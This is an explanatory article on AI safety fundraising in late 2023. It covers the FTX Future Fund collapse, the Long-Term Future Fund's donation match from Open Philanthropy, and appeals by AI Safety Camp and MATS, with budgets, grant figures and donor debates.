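# AI safety fundraising appeals in the 2023 giving season

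## Why were AI safety groups short of money at the end of 2023?

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. In 2023 the large AI companies paid for their own safety teams. Most of the work outside those companies (independent research, training for newcomers, think tanks, advocacy) relied on donations, most of which came from a handful of very rich donors. Late that year, several groups asked a wider public for money. They included the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which pools donations and makes mostly small grants; AI Safety Camp and MATS, which train new researchers; and activists who wanted a pause in AI development.

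AI safety groups appealed for money mainly on two websites, the EA Forum and LessWrong. The EA Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where their money and careers will do the most good. LessWrong is an older site about reasoning and the risks of AI, with many of the same readers. A group that wants money writes a post about its record, its budget and its plans for any extra money, and links to a donation page. Readers then question the group in the comments. The audience is small, but many of its members give away a fixed part of their income, and professional grantmakers read the same posts. In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (updated in January 2024), Stephen McAleese estimated that the roughly 8,000 members of Giving What We Can, who pledge at least a tenth of their lifetime income to charity, gave only about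 $1 million a year to AI safety.

December matters to fundraisers because American donors must give by the 31st to deduct a gift from that year's taxable income, and because people who give a tenth of their income often donate once a year. Fundraisers call this period giving season. In 2023 the EA Forum ran events around it, including a week of posts on how groups would use extra money and a vote on how to split a shared fund. Giving season comes every year, but there were so many appeals in 2023 in good part because of an event a year earlier.

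### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022, mostly with money from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By June it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments across several causes, according to Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*. McAleese put the AI safety part at about $32 million between February and August 2022. That is around 70% of what Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, spent on AI safety in the whole of 2023. (The New York Times arrived at a much bigger number, more than $530 million given or promised to over 70 AI organizations, which *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* relayed. But $500 million of that went to one company, Anthropic.)

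FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, and the staff of its Future Fund resigned at about the same time. Their open letter said there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor", as Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reported. Bloomberg News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire* cited a person familiar with the fund who said that about $90 million in promised grants would never be paid. Korbinian Kettnaker had started a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge, relying on a $158,000 grant from the fund. Howcroft found that the money had not arrived by November, that Kettnaker's college gave him until the end of January to replace it, and that he left on February 1. In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, Open Philanthropy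 invited affected grantees to apply for funding, but warned that it expected to raise its standards and might turn down "a sizeable fraction" of them.

The bankrupt estate might demand money back from groups that FTX had already paid, which lawyers call a clawback. Open Philanthropy's managing counsel explained the rules in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022). The estate can most easily pursue payments from the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, which here meant from about August 11, 2022. It can also reach back two years if it alleges that the debtor moved assets out to frustrate its creditors, even if the recipient knew of nothing improper. Since the Future Fund was nine months old, the two-year rule covered every grant it had made.

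In February 2023 FTX's new management asked recipients of its payments to return the money by the end of the month. A bankruptcy lawyer told Howcroft that many grantees would wait rather than return it, and that the estate had two years from the bankruptcy filing to bring claims. The estate therefore had until November 2024, well after the 2023 giving season. A cautious group could have plenty of money in the bank but not dare to spend any of it. Bloomberg News reported that the pandemic charity 1Day Sooner left a $350,000 grant untouched. AI Safety Camp also froze FTX money. The Alignment Research Center said that it would return $1.25 million, which it believed belonged "morally (if not legally)" to FTX's customers or creditors. Longterm Wiki has a copy of the statement.

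The caution turned out to be reasonable. On October 25, 2023, just before giving season, FTX's bankruptcy estate asked a court for a subpoena over at least $6.5 million that FTX had transferred to the Center for AI Safety, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). By May 2024 the estate had recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court. *FTX Examiner Report*, a post that relays this figure, adds that many recipients of less than $50,000 had received clawback letters.

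The largest loss was money that nobody had yet promised. In autumn 2023, people who followed effective altruism funding estimated this loss at several hundred million dollars a year across all causes. Open Philanthropy had expected even more. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that it had been predicting, "very wrongly, in hindsight", that the Future Fund would eventually give away tens of billions of dollars. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) explained that the fund's collapse cut Open Philanthropy's estimate of future money for work on global catastrophic risks (chiefly AI and pandemics) by more than half.

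The loss of FTX's expected future donations mattered because people had already acted on the forecasts. Grantees had made plans based on FTX's promises, and Open Philanthropy had relaxed its standards. Berger gives the example of Wytham Abbey, an event space in Oxford that Open Philanthropy helped to buy when FTX made resources look abundant. Open Philanthropy later asked the owner to sell it.

### Who was left to pay

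Open Philanthropy mostly advises Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna on where to give their fortune. McAleese used its grants database to count about $46 million for AI safety in 2023, roughly 6% of the more than $750 million that Open Philanthropy gave to all causes. The table compares this with the amounts from other funders. The first three amounts are McAleese's counts of grants made, and most of the others are amounts that funders had committed or announced.

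| Funder | AI safety money, 2023 | Typical recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | about $46 million | organizations; median grant $257,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), financed mainly by Jaan Tallinn | about $30 million, including the new Lightspeed Grants | organizations; median grant $100,000 |
| LTFF | about $4.3 million | individuals and small projects; median grant $25,000 |
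| Manifund, a site for public funding requests, new in 2023 | about $2 million, partly for neighboring causes | projects that its regrantors choose; each has a budget to give away on their own judgment |
| The Foresight Institute's AI safety fund, new in 2023 | $1 million to $1.2 million | AI safety projects |
| US National Science Foundation | $10 million, partly from Open Philanthropy | universities and research nonprofits |
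| Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | $10 million, announced in October | work on testing AI models |
| OpenAI | $10 million, announced in December | technical research |

Open Philanthropy gave 57% of what the top three funders gave. Its share of all the sums in the table is about 40%, but that figure is misleading for 2023 because McAleese's January 2025 update of the *Overview* assigns nearly all of OpenAI's money, and the first $3 million from the Frontier Model Forum, to 2024. The $46 million listed for Open Philanthropy may also be too low. It paid for much of its research mentoring, courses and career grants through a separate program on catastrophic risks, and an AI safety count can easily miss this spending. Its share of the philanthropic money seems to have been somewhat over half. Individual groups could depend on it far more heavily. Benjamin Todd, who helped to recommend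 grants for the SFF, wrote a year later in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* that a single donor often supplied 80% of an organization's funding.

Open Philanthropy did not make up the shortfall, partly because it had less money. Its available assets fell by about half during 2022, largely because Meta's share price dropped, and had recovered only about half of that loss by early 2024. Early in 2023 it lifted a pause on new commitments on catastrophic risks, but it also raised its standard for grants after FTX collapsed. Berger acknowledged in March 2024 that grantmaking in this area "hasn't increased much yet".

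Open Philanthropy was also short of staff. Between 2019 and 2022 its grants on catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold, while the number of people handling them only doubled. In September 2023 it had one grantmaker, Ajeya Cotra, working mainly on technical AI safety. A small project could therefore go without a grant because nobody had time to assess it, so a rejection or silence was weaker evidence of a project's quality than donors might assume.

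Established groups could not count on continued funding from Open Philanthropy either. In October 2023, it gave the Center for AI Safety an exit grant of $1,866,559, enough for about a year of operations, after which the center would need other funders (*Center for AI Safety Exit Grant*, 2023). Open Philanthropy was also loosening its ties with the LTFF, where small applicants had usually gone for funding.

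The SFF, by contrast, gave more. It had given roughly $18 million to all causes in 2022, and its AI safety grants alone came to about $30 million in 2023. With the new industry and government money as well, the field as a whole was probably not short of funds. But little of the new money was available to the groups appealing to the public. A fund that pays for tests of AI models, for example, doesn't cover training camps or protest campaigns.

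Many more people were also seeking grants in 2023, which made them harder to get for small groups and single researchers. ChatGPT had drawn many newcomers to the field, and Berger estimated that the set of projects good enough for Open Philanthropy to fund had been growing by around 50% a year. Lightspeed Grants, which had $5 million to give out in 2023, received about 600 applications requesting about $150 million in total, or thirty times as much. Many of those applications were presumably weak, so the ratio doesn't measure a funding gap. McAleese thought that the field lacked experienced leaders and mentors as well as money.

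The field has since grown but still depends on the same donor, Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* of mid-2026 puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at $400 million in 2025, about 72% of the total for the funders listed. The bulletin projects that it will give $1 billion in 2026, but that its share will fall to around 56% because other large funders are arriving.

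### What an extra donation buys

The 2023 appeals and donors' arguments about them rely on three terms, which an invented example can explain. Suppose a research school spends $200,000 a year on 20 students. Most of that is rent and salaries, so it could take an extra student for $4,000. A foundation has already promised the $200,000.

*Marginal funding* is the next money the school receives beyond what it expects. Another $20,000 would pay for five more students at $4,000 each, although the average student costs $10,000. A donor should consider those five places and who would fill them. The school's overall record is only indirect evidence, since the five may be applicants it would otherwise have rejected.

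Now suppose the foundation would also have paid for the five extra places if nobody else had. If a donor gives $20,000, the foundation keeps its own $20,000, and the school has the same amount of money as it would have had without the donor. This problem is called *fungibility*. The donor has in effect paid for whatever the foundation does with the money it saved, which may be better or worse than the school.

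In a *donation match*, a funder promises to add a set amount for each dollar that others give, usually up to a cap. If a foundation matches gifts to a school dollar for dollar up to $20,000, a $5,000 gift brings the school $10,000. But the match truly doubles the gift only if the foundation would otherwise have kept its money or spent it on something less useful. If the foundation would have given the school the full $20,000 anyway, or if other donors were sure to reach the cap, the $5,000 gift adds only $5,000.

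Fungibility is a serious worry in a field where one funder pays for more than half of the work, because a gift to a group that this funder likes may only replace money the funder would have given. The worry is much weaker for groups that the funder has turned down or has no time to assess. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argues that outside money can even draw out more from Coefficient Giving's main donor. Many grantees want only a minority of their income from any single source, it says, so a dollar from someone else can release about a dollar more. This mechanism is plausible, although Coefficient Giving was recruiting donors at the time and the argument fits large policy groups better than small training programs.

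We can also roughly estimate how much the FTX collapse raised the value of a marginal dollar. When it lacks clear data, Open Philanthropy assumes that the good done by a field grows with the logarithm of its funding. The value of the next dollar is then proportional to 1/*F*, where *F* is total funding, so halving the funding doubles that value. Since Open Philanthropy's estimate of future funding had fallen by more than half, Berger concluded that marginal grants had become more than twice as cost-effective. This result depends on funders having picked the best projects first, and on an earlier forecast that was badly wrong. If the Future Fund was never going to give tens of billions, extra money had always been worth more than Open Philanthropy thought, and the collapse only revealed this. Both readings have much the same implication for a donor choosing where to give in December 2023.

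## What did the Long-Term Future Fund ask for, and did its donation match work?

The LTFF did not wait for December. Its appeal began in August 2023, when its largest donor changed the terms on which it gave.

On August 2, EA Funds, the organization that runs the LTFF, announced that Open Philanthropy would no longer give the fund a fixed grant. For the next six months, Open Philanthropy would add $2 for every $1 that other people donated, up to $3.5 million. It offered the same terms to the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), a sister fund that supports projects building the effective altruism community. The chairs of both funds also worked at Open Philanthropy, and both were stepping down. Max Daniel left the EAIF post that day, and Asya Bergal planned to leave the LTFF post in October.

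Linch Zhang, an LTFF fund manager who posts as Linch, and Caleb Parikh, the head of EA Funds, published the full appeal on August 29. According to Linch (2023), Open Philanthropy provided 40% of the LTFF's funding in 2022 and 84% of the EAIF's. The LTFF received $7.4 million in donations that year and the EAIF received $10 million, so Open Philanthropy gave them roughly $3 million and $8.4 million. If the LTFF's donors used up the match, the fund would get more from Open Philanthropy in six months than in all of 2022, so the new terms were not obviously a cut for it. The EAIF would get money from Open Philanthropy at a lower rate than in 2022 even if its donors used up the match.

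### Why both sides wanted distance

EA Funds hoped small projects would depend less on a single funder and feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy. It also wanted to fund work Open Philanthropy considered less promising. The old arrangement had also affected decisions inside the funds. Some managers wanted to give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than either the head of EA Funds or Open Philanthropy's own grantmaker thought necessary.

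Claire Zabel, who supervised both chairs at Open Philanthropy and sat on the board of EA Funds' parent charity, explained Open Philanthropy's position. Zabel wrote that Open Philanthropy wanted other grantmakers in the field to guard against its own blind spots, but also wanted to save its money for the projects it thought best. Zabel added that donors should not read the match as a strong endorsement of the funds. Each side also worried that the other's actions could damage its reputation.

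EA Funds admitted drawbacks: its staff would have to spend much more time raising money, the funds would probably have to reject applications they thought were good, and new chairs would be hard to find. One commenter on the appeal suspected that the funds might no longer meet Open Philanthropy's raised standards, and that the match was a polite way to end its support. Zabel's statement doesn't rule this out, although she credits the funds with reasonable processes and with finding valuable projects that Open Philanthropy had not come across.

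Open Philanthropy also would not match anyone who gave the two funds more than $5 million a year, or who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to the wider field. Zabel reasoned that matching such large donors might make the funds more dependent on the people who already dominated the field.

### How much the LTFF needed

The LTFF wanted to make $1 million of grants a month. This was ambitious, because it had paid out $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023, or about $760,000 a month (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). The fund also proposed that its donors start to cover part of EA Funds' running costs, at $200,000 over six months. Together with six months of grants, this came to $6.2 million.

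To reach $6.2 million, the fund needed $2.7 million from donors and $3.5 million from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy would give two dollars for each dollar donated, up to that $3.5 million, so the match would run out once donors had given $1.75 million. The fund expected about $700,000 in donations without any appeal, so it asked for an extra $2 million, of which only the first $1.05 million would be matched.

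The August 2 announcement had put the extra donations needed at $1.27 million. It divided an estimated shortfall of $3.84 million by three, as if Open Philanthropy would add two dollars for every extra dollar donated. But with the $720,000 expected anyway, donations would total $1.99 million, and matching them would take almost $4 million from Open Philanthropy, nearly $500,000 above the cap. With the cap included, donors would have had to give about $1.78 million extra to cover $6 million of grants. The $200,000 for running costs explains the rest of the increase to $2 million.

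The EAIF's estimate did not have this problem. The fund wanted $5 million and asked donors for about $1.7 million, just under the amount at which its own match would run out.

### What the extra money would buy

The Long-Term Future Fund was unusually specific about its marginal grants, which Linch and Parikh set out on August 10 in *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* One fund manager investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5, others may add scores, and the fund makes the grant if the average passes a threshold. Parikh ranked six months of applications by score, then added up their costs from the top to see how far down the list each budget would reach. Linch blended some of the real applications into fictional ones. The table gives examples of what each budget would fund that the one above it would not.

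| Budget for six months | Threshold | Examples of added grants |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | far above 2.9 | $55,000 for a computer science PhD to look for new ways that AI models fail |
| $1 million | above 2.9 | $120,000 for a year of research on interpreting AI models; $7,500 to help a physics PhD student move into AI safety |
| $5 million | 2.5, as from November 2022 to July 2023 | $75,000 for a recent master's graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher; $15,000 to translate a blog series on AI into Spanish |
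| $7.5 million | 2.0, as before November 2022 | $58,000 for a communications firm to train staff at other organizations |
| $10 million | lower than ever before | $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the fund managers don't think matters much |

The LTFF then had reserves and firm promises of about $1 million, and it had raised its threshold to 2.9. Donations would mostly determine whether it could fund the grants in the $5 million row. Linch described a common borderline applicant as a student or recent graduate of a top university, with some signs of commitment and a research idea that a mentor likes but the fund managers don't. A typical application like this would have narrowly missed a threshold of 2.5 and narrowly passed one of 2.0. The ranking is rough, since the fund managers score carefully only near the threshold.

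In mid-November Parikh published a second list, also lightly fictionalized, of ten applications the fund had narrowly rejected for lack of money. Funding all ten would have cost $467,000. The largest request was $130,000 for a year of independent research on AI alignment, and the smallest was $7,000 for work on how AI models learn social norms. A British fellow at a Washington think tank, who had informal job offers from the US government, wanted $10,000 for help getting a green card. Another applicant wanted $25,000 to study how Australia could cope with a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere.

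The match was still open, so about $156,000 in donations would have paid for all ten. But the ten were among the most promising recent rejections, and a short description leaves out most of what matters about an applicant. As Parikh said, a donor who found the list unexciting had a good reason to give elsewhere.

### What donors gave, and when

By September 13, donors had given or firmly promised about $1.1 million to the LTFF and $500,000 to the EAIF. Linch announced that neither fund was still "very funding constrained" for the six months in question. This understated the shortfall, because even with the match, the LTFF could spend only about $550,000 a month, a little over half its target, and the EAIF could spend $250,000 against a target of $800,000. Linch added that both could still make good grants with more money.

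Giving then slowed. Donors had used $1.28 million of the LTFF's $1.75 million matching allowance by mid-November, and they reached the limit by December 21. The EAIF had drawn only $1.3 million of its possible $3.5 million by then, and Linch expected it to still be below its limit at the end of January. EA Funds was still working out a clearer purpose for the EAIF, which is unlikely to have helped its fundraising.

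The LTFF's donors and Open Philanthropy had supplied about $5.25 million of the $6.2 million by December 21, with the last days of giving season remaining. The fund's grantmaking recovered but did not reach the planned pace. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, reported $6.29 million in recommended grants over eleven months, of which the fund had paid $5.36 million. Recommendations averaged about $570,000 a month, although the period includes three months before the match began. The fund accepted 19% of applications, down from 37% in the previous sixteen months. Its funding threshold peaked around September 2023 and had returned to roughly its early 2023 level by spring 2024.

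The EAIF stayed much smaller than it had hoped. According to Linch (2024), in *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund*, it paid out $1.39 million between mid-June 2023 and the end of March 2024. At the rate it had wanted, it would have paid out that much in less than two months.

Oliver Habryka, an LTFF fund manager who also runs LessWrong, had urged donors to give immediately rather than in December. Habryka thought the next $430,000, or $1.3 million with the match, would go to some of the best grants available in Habryka's time as a grantmaker. Many applications could not wait, including a batch from people who had just finished the MATS training program, and larger funders would probably arrive by December. Habryka was much less sure about money beyond roughly $2 million, and had reservations about the fund itself.

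Parikh's gut impression was that $100 in August was as useful to the funds as $140 three months later, or $350 after six months, when the match would have ended. A commenter found this implausible, because if a short delay mattered that much, the LTFF could pay researchers half their money now and the rest when December's donations came in. Linch replied that researchers on three-month grants would spend much of their time looking for jobs. Linch was also comparing money in hand with money that a donor was only thinking of giving, and said that the fund might borrow against a firm promise. Parikh's six-month figure is also odd because the match alone turned $100 into $300, which leaves only about 17% for the delay, less than the 40% Parikh allowed for three months.

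I'd put more weight on the threshold, which was highest around September and then fell, so the earliest gifts probably paid for stronger applications than the December ones did. This supports Habryka's advice for the first $430,000. But donors had passed that amount by September 13, and after that they had much less to lose by waiting. The match stayed open until shortly before Christmas.

### Did the match make donations less fungible?

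The LTFF said in its appeal that under the old fixed grants, an extra $1 from the public might lead Open Philanthropy to give the fund $1 less, but with the match it led Open Philanthropy to give $2 more. As far as the LTFF's own income went, the match was an improvement.

Zabel said that the money behind the match "would likely be used for other grantmaking projects" in Open Philanthropy's longtermist portfolio, which pays for work meant to protect humanity's long-run future. So a donor who triggered the $2 match was probably taking that $2 away from those other grants.

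Linch worked through two cases in the comments, and one formula covers both. If a dollar in Open Philanthropy's other grants does *v* times as much good as a dollar at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a matched $1 gift does as much good as 1 + 2(1 − *v*) dollars at the LTFF. The gift is worth $2.80 if *v* is 0.1 and $1.20 if *v* is 0.9. If *v* is 1, the match adds nothing. Above 1.5, the gift does net harm because it takes money from much better grants. The LTFF acknowledged the problem in its August 10 post, telling donors to give elsewhere if they knew of something between one and three times as good, depending on their opinion of Open Philanthropy's marginal grants.

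So the match gave real leverage to donors who thought the LTFF chose grants better than Open Philanthropy did, but the tripling added little for donors who trusted the two about equally. This fits Zabel's stated purpose of amplifying the judgment of people outside Open Philanthropy.

LTFF donors reached the match cap more than a month before the deadline, so a typical small gift probably made Open Philanthropy's money arrive sooner without adding to the total. The EAIF was well short of its cap, so each dollar donated there still brought in $2 that the fund would not otherwise have received. Linch concluded on December 21 that donors who rated the two funds about equally, and above Open Philanthropy's other grants, might do better to choose the EAIF.

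The match may still have persuaded people to give. LTFF donors gave about $1.75 million in under five months, two and a half times what the fund had expected in six months. But the fund was also publicizing an emergency, and giving season had begun by the end of that period, so it's impossible to tell from the totals how much of the increase came from the match. The match clearly got the LTFF $3.5 million from Open Philanthropy. Whether it made the world's donations do more good depends on *v*, which nobody had measured. EA Funds was only starting to arrange outside evaluations of its past grants.

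### Reasons not to donate

The appeal listed reasons not to donate to the funds. The LTFF has less control over its grantees than a director has over staff, so it is less able to stop someone from publishing dangerous information or embarrassing the field. Pooling donations also concentrates decisions in one grantmaker. Small grants support a community of people who live from one application to the next, some of whom might do more good in an ordinary job in technology, policy or academia. EA Funds considered these problems structural and did not expect to solve them.

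It was more hopeful about fixing other problems. The median applicant waited about four weeks for a decision, and rejected applicants generally got no feedback. The fund managers seldom looked for projects themselves. They also lacked expertise in some areas. The LTFF covers biological risks, for example, but had no technical expert in biosecurity.

A LessWrong user called sapphire had a deeper objection. They wrote that they would have donated $300,000 to $400,000 that day if they had not worried that AI safety work was really helping to advance AI capabilities. With the match, the fund would have received around $1 million. Several fund managers replied individually, but Zhang and colleagues later wrote that the managers could not offer strong assurances that their work was not doing harm.

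### What became of the fund

The separation from Open Philanthropy was only partial. Parikh took over as LTFF chair, and Linch joined EA Funds full time. In December 2023 the team launched the ARM Fund, the fund for AI safety alone that the August appeal had promised. It planned to start making grants in early 2024, according to its *Grants* page. But Open Philanthropy kept paying for the staff and administration behind the grants. Its *EA Funds operating expenses 2025* (2025) lists $602,000 for these expenses. When EA Funds merged into the Centre for Effective Altruism, it expected that support to continue through the center's budget, according to *EA Funds and CEA are merging*.

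The fund's public ambitions had shrunk by the next giving season. In 2023 it wanted to grant $12 million a year. In December 2024 its *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* argued that it needed "well over $1M annually", enough for more than ten person-years of work. The second figure was for the smallest useful size, so the two are not directly comparable. The Animal Welfare Fund, another part of EA Funds, later reported that grantmaking had paused across the organization in June and July 2025.

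In 2026 the fund managers decided to close the LTFF. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* doesn't mention a shortage of donations. Parikh wrote that many other funders now made grants in AI safety and the managers had better uses for their time. Many of the unusual grants Parikh liked best had also created legal work and risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism. When EA Funds announced a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, it counted more than 820 LTFF grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. The LTFF paid out about half of that money between January 2022 and March 2024.

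The LTFF had about $3.7 million left when it announced the closure, slightly more than Open Philanthropy's entire match. It planned to give about $0.9 million to its successor and $2.8 million to existing applicants and other projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new joint funding process that Habryka had started. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funded the 2023 match, is among the other donors in Lightcone Commons' first round. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), Giving What We Can said it expected the LTFF's managers to allocate the final balance in late 2026. Giving What We Can had relied on the LTFF since 2023 to direct some of its donors' money, but it would not recommend the new fund until it had evaluated that fund's grants.

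## What did AI Safety Camp and MATS ask for, and what did they raise?

The LTFF was one of the funders that had turned down AI Safety Camp, an online program in which small teams spend about three months on an AI safety project. In December 2023 the camp's organizers asked the public for enough money to run it again. The camp had no major funder, so donations might decide whether it continued. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a selective program in Berkeley, was raising money around the same time. Open Philanthropy paid for much of MATS, so the program was going ahead anyway and donations would add places to it.

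### What the camp needed

The camp started in 2018 and had run eight editions with 251 participants. Anyone could apply to lead a project, and if the organizers accepted the plan, the applicant chose their own team. Remmelt Ellen oversaw the projects that aimed to stop or restrict AI development. Linda Linsefors, who started the first camp, oversaw the other projects.

AI Safety Camp said that some of its earlier grants had come from FTX, and that after the exchange collapsed, the organizers froze $255,000, including a year of salary for three staff, in case it was clawed back. The operations coordinator left, and Ellen and Linsefors ran the ninth edition, which began in January 2024, as volunteers. They still had $99,000 from the SFF, but could spend it only on participant stipends.

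The organizers published two example budgets for a tenth edition. The cheap version cost $58,000, nearly all of it to pay two organizers $7,000 a month each for four months. They would get the projects started but give the teams no continuous support. The normal version cost $313,000, which covered three organizers for six months and $185,000 in stipends, at $1,500 for each research lead and $1,000 for each team member.

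The camp therefore needed the first $58,000 to happen at all. Another $70,000 would improve how it was run, and everything after that would go to participants as stipends. In the comments on the following year's appeal, Remmelt's *We don't want to post again "This might be the last AI Safety Camp"* (2025), Linsefors agreed that the stipends were the least cost-effective part of the program and probably brought little more than 20% of its value.

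### Manifund's minimum threshold

On January 24, 2024, the organizers published a second post, *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. A private donor had given €5,000 since December, and five people had offered a total of $7,000 on Manifund. Manifund returns donors' money if the offers to a project don't reach its minimum by the deadline. AI Safety Camp had set its minimum at $28,000, so it would lose the $7,000 unless others offered $21,000 more.

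The rule protects donors from paying for a project that raises too little to go ahead. It also makes an early offer fairly safe, and it gives a lot of leverage to whoever brings the total up to the minimum. The camp's $28,000 minimum offered less protection than it seemed to, because it would pay two organizers for only two months, half as long as in the cheap budget. In the LessWrong comments on AI Safety Camp's post, Linsefors said she thought Ellen had chosen the figure in the hope that more money would come from elsewhere. She said that if they got only $28,000, they would try to run something like a camp, and she would probably quit afterward.

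Manifund extended the deadline by two weeks at the organizers' request, and the offers passed the minimum. By January 2025, AI Safety Camp counted $65,500 from donors on Manifund and $7,500 from other private donors. Another $30,000 came from the SFF's speculation grantors, who can make small grants before the fund's main round. The SFF did not give the camp a grant in the main round.

At the end of April 2024, the organizers had just enough money to pay themselves for one more camp, according to AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*. The ninth camp had just finished, with more participants (159) and fewer staff (two) than any before it. Ellen later reported that the organizers had also found money for back pay and for a third organizer on a trial basis.

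The tenth edition ran in early 2025 and cost $189,000. Of that, $110,000 went to salaries for three organizers and $76,000 to stipends for research leads and for participants from low-income countries. The gifts and grants in the January 2025 count total $103,000, so at least $86,000 must have come from other sources, perhaps including money left over from earlier camps. Small donors kept the camp going during the months when it had no other funding, but they did not pay for most of the tenth edition.

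### What donors bought at MATS

MATS pairs each scholar with an experienced researcher for two weeks of training and two months of research. It provides housing, an office and a stipend, which was $12,000 in winter 2023–24. Its summer 2023 cohort had 60 scholars and 15 mentors. In October, when it opened applications for the winter program, MATS said it was "currently funding constrained" and asked for donations to support more scholars.

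On Manifund, MATS set a goal of $1 million and quoted a cost of about $35,000 per scholar, not counting staff time. Ryan Kidd of MATS later reported that donors had paid for 8.5 extra scholars in the winter program at $22,400 each, or about $190,000. At $35,000 each, the same money would have paid for only five or six. The extra scholars presumably cost less because MATS had already covered some shared costs.

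By late 2024, donations through Manifund had supported about 11 extra MATS scholars. At $22,400 to $24,400 per scholar (the higher figure is MATS's estimate for summer 2024), those donations came to roughly $250,000, a quarter of the goal.

In November 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended grants of $732,631 to AI Safety Support, a charity that helped to run MATS, and $2,641,368 to the program's other partner, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. These grants came to almost $3.4 million, about 18 times what the Manifund donors gave for the winter program. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, lists the dates in its grant records, *AI Safety Support* (2023) and *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2023).

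But that ratio probably overstates the gap for the winter cohort. Open Philanthropy assigned only the $732,631 to winter 2023–24 and did not specify a cohort for the larger sum. It had given the Berkeley initiative $428,942 for the summer 2023 cohort, so $2.6 million looks like more than one cohort's share. MATS also mentioned a recent Open Philanthropy grant that covered 12 months of running costs but not the cost of another cohort, and this grant may have been part of the $2.6 million. In May 2024 Open Philanthropy (2024) recommended a further $2,381,609 for the program. The donors' $190,000 equaled between 6% and 26% of Open Philanthropy's support for the winter cohort, depending on how much of the November money went to that cohort.

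Fungibility is a bigger worry for MATS than for the camp, since Open Philanthropy might have paid for some of the 8.5 scholars. But MATS had already limited the size of its summer cohort for lack of money. It also expected to accept only 3% to 5% of its 1,220 applicants for summer 2024, so the people just below the cutoff were probably strong.

### The dispute over the camp

Many readers were surprised that a well-known program had no money. Others thought the funders might have had reasons to decline. A commenter named Thomas gave the most detailed criticism under the January 2024 post, and estimated a more than 30% chance that funders had declined for some good reason.

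Thomas pointed out that only two of the papers on the camp's list were from after 2021. One had appeared in a second-tier journal and the other in a conference workshop, although the most recent completed camp had 52 participants. MATS had become more prestigious, so the camp probably no longer attracted the best people. Ellen also kept promoting the work of Forrest Landry, who argues that nobody could keep a sufficiently advanced AI under control. Thomas was 90% sure that this work was worthless, and quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had written that "the entire scientific community would probably consider this writing to be crankery". Thomas argued that if Ellen couldn't tell good research from bad, she would have trouble selecting projects for the camp.

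The point about papers is weak. Lucius Bushnaq of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, who had given the €5,000, replied that the list had only eight papers in total. The early camps, which Thomas's own colleagues praised, had not produced many papers either. Linsefors added that most of the camp's value came from what people learned there and did afterward.

Responding to the point about competition from MATS, Linsefors said the two programs served different people. MATS relies on a small pool of well-known mentors, while the camp lets unknown researchers lead projects. People with jobs can also join the camp because it is part-time and online. She argued that MATS-style programs are the only ones worth running only if top talent is all that matters and MATS never rejects anyone worth accepting. But critics need only think that the camp finds too few of the people MATS misses to justify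 its cost. Linsefors had some evidence that it does find such people, because several camp participants later got into MATS.

The camp was cheap compared with MATS. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo who had attended both programs, found MATS more useful but guessed that the camp cost about a fiftieth as much. Ellen put the camp's cost at $600 to $3,000 per participant, or between a fifty-eighth and a twelfth of the $35,000 that MATS quoted.

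Apollo was the defenders' best example. Bushnaq counted four camp alumni among the six people on its interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of AI models. He thought there was a good chance he would never have entered the field without the camp. But people who succeeded and stayed in AI safety are the most likely to appear in such a thread. One participant in the previous camp had told the organizers that they regretted joining.

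Ellen apologized for sharing some of Landry's writing before it was polished, but stood by the argument and said that Anders Sandberg, a longtime existential risk researcher, had discussed it in depth. Linsefors noted that she and Ellen chose projects independently and that most were hers. The camp still counted Landry's work among its successes. The largest item in its list of $613,000 in later grants to camp projects was $170,000 from the SFF for research on the limits of controlling AI, the work Thomas objected to.

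### What the funders' refusals were worth as evidence

Habryka had assessed the camp for the LTFF and explained the refusal in the same thread. The new format depended heavily on the research leads, so Habryka judged them and their teams directly, and was unexcited by almost all of them. Habryka considered funding only the promising teams, but there were too few, and the leads seemed much worse than in past years. Habryka still thought well of the LTFF's grants to earlier camps.

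This objection is stronger than Thomas's because it explains why a good record might not carry over to the new format. Bushnaq disagreed after looking briefly at the ninth edition's projects, which seemed to him no worse on average than those in his own year. He and Habryka may have been judging different camps, since Habryka recalled assessing the 2023 edition. That edition had also used the new format and was over by then, but neither of them cited its results.

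According to the organizers, the same evaluator handled their latest applications to both the LTFF and the SFF and was too busy to look closely, so two of the refusals were largely one person's opinion.

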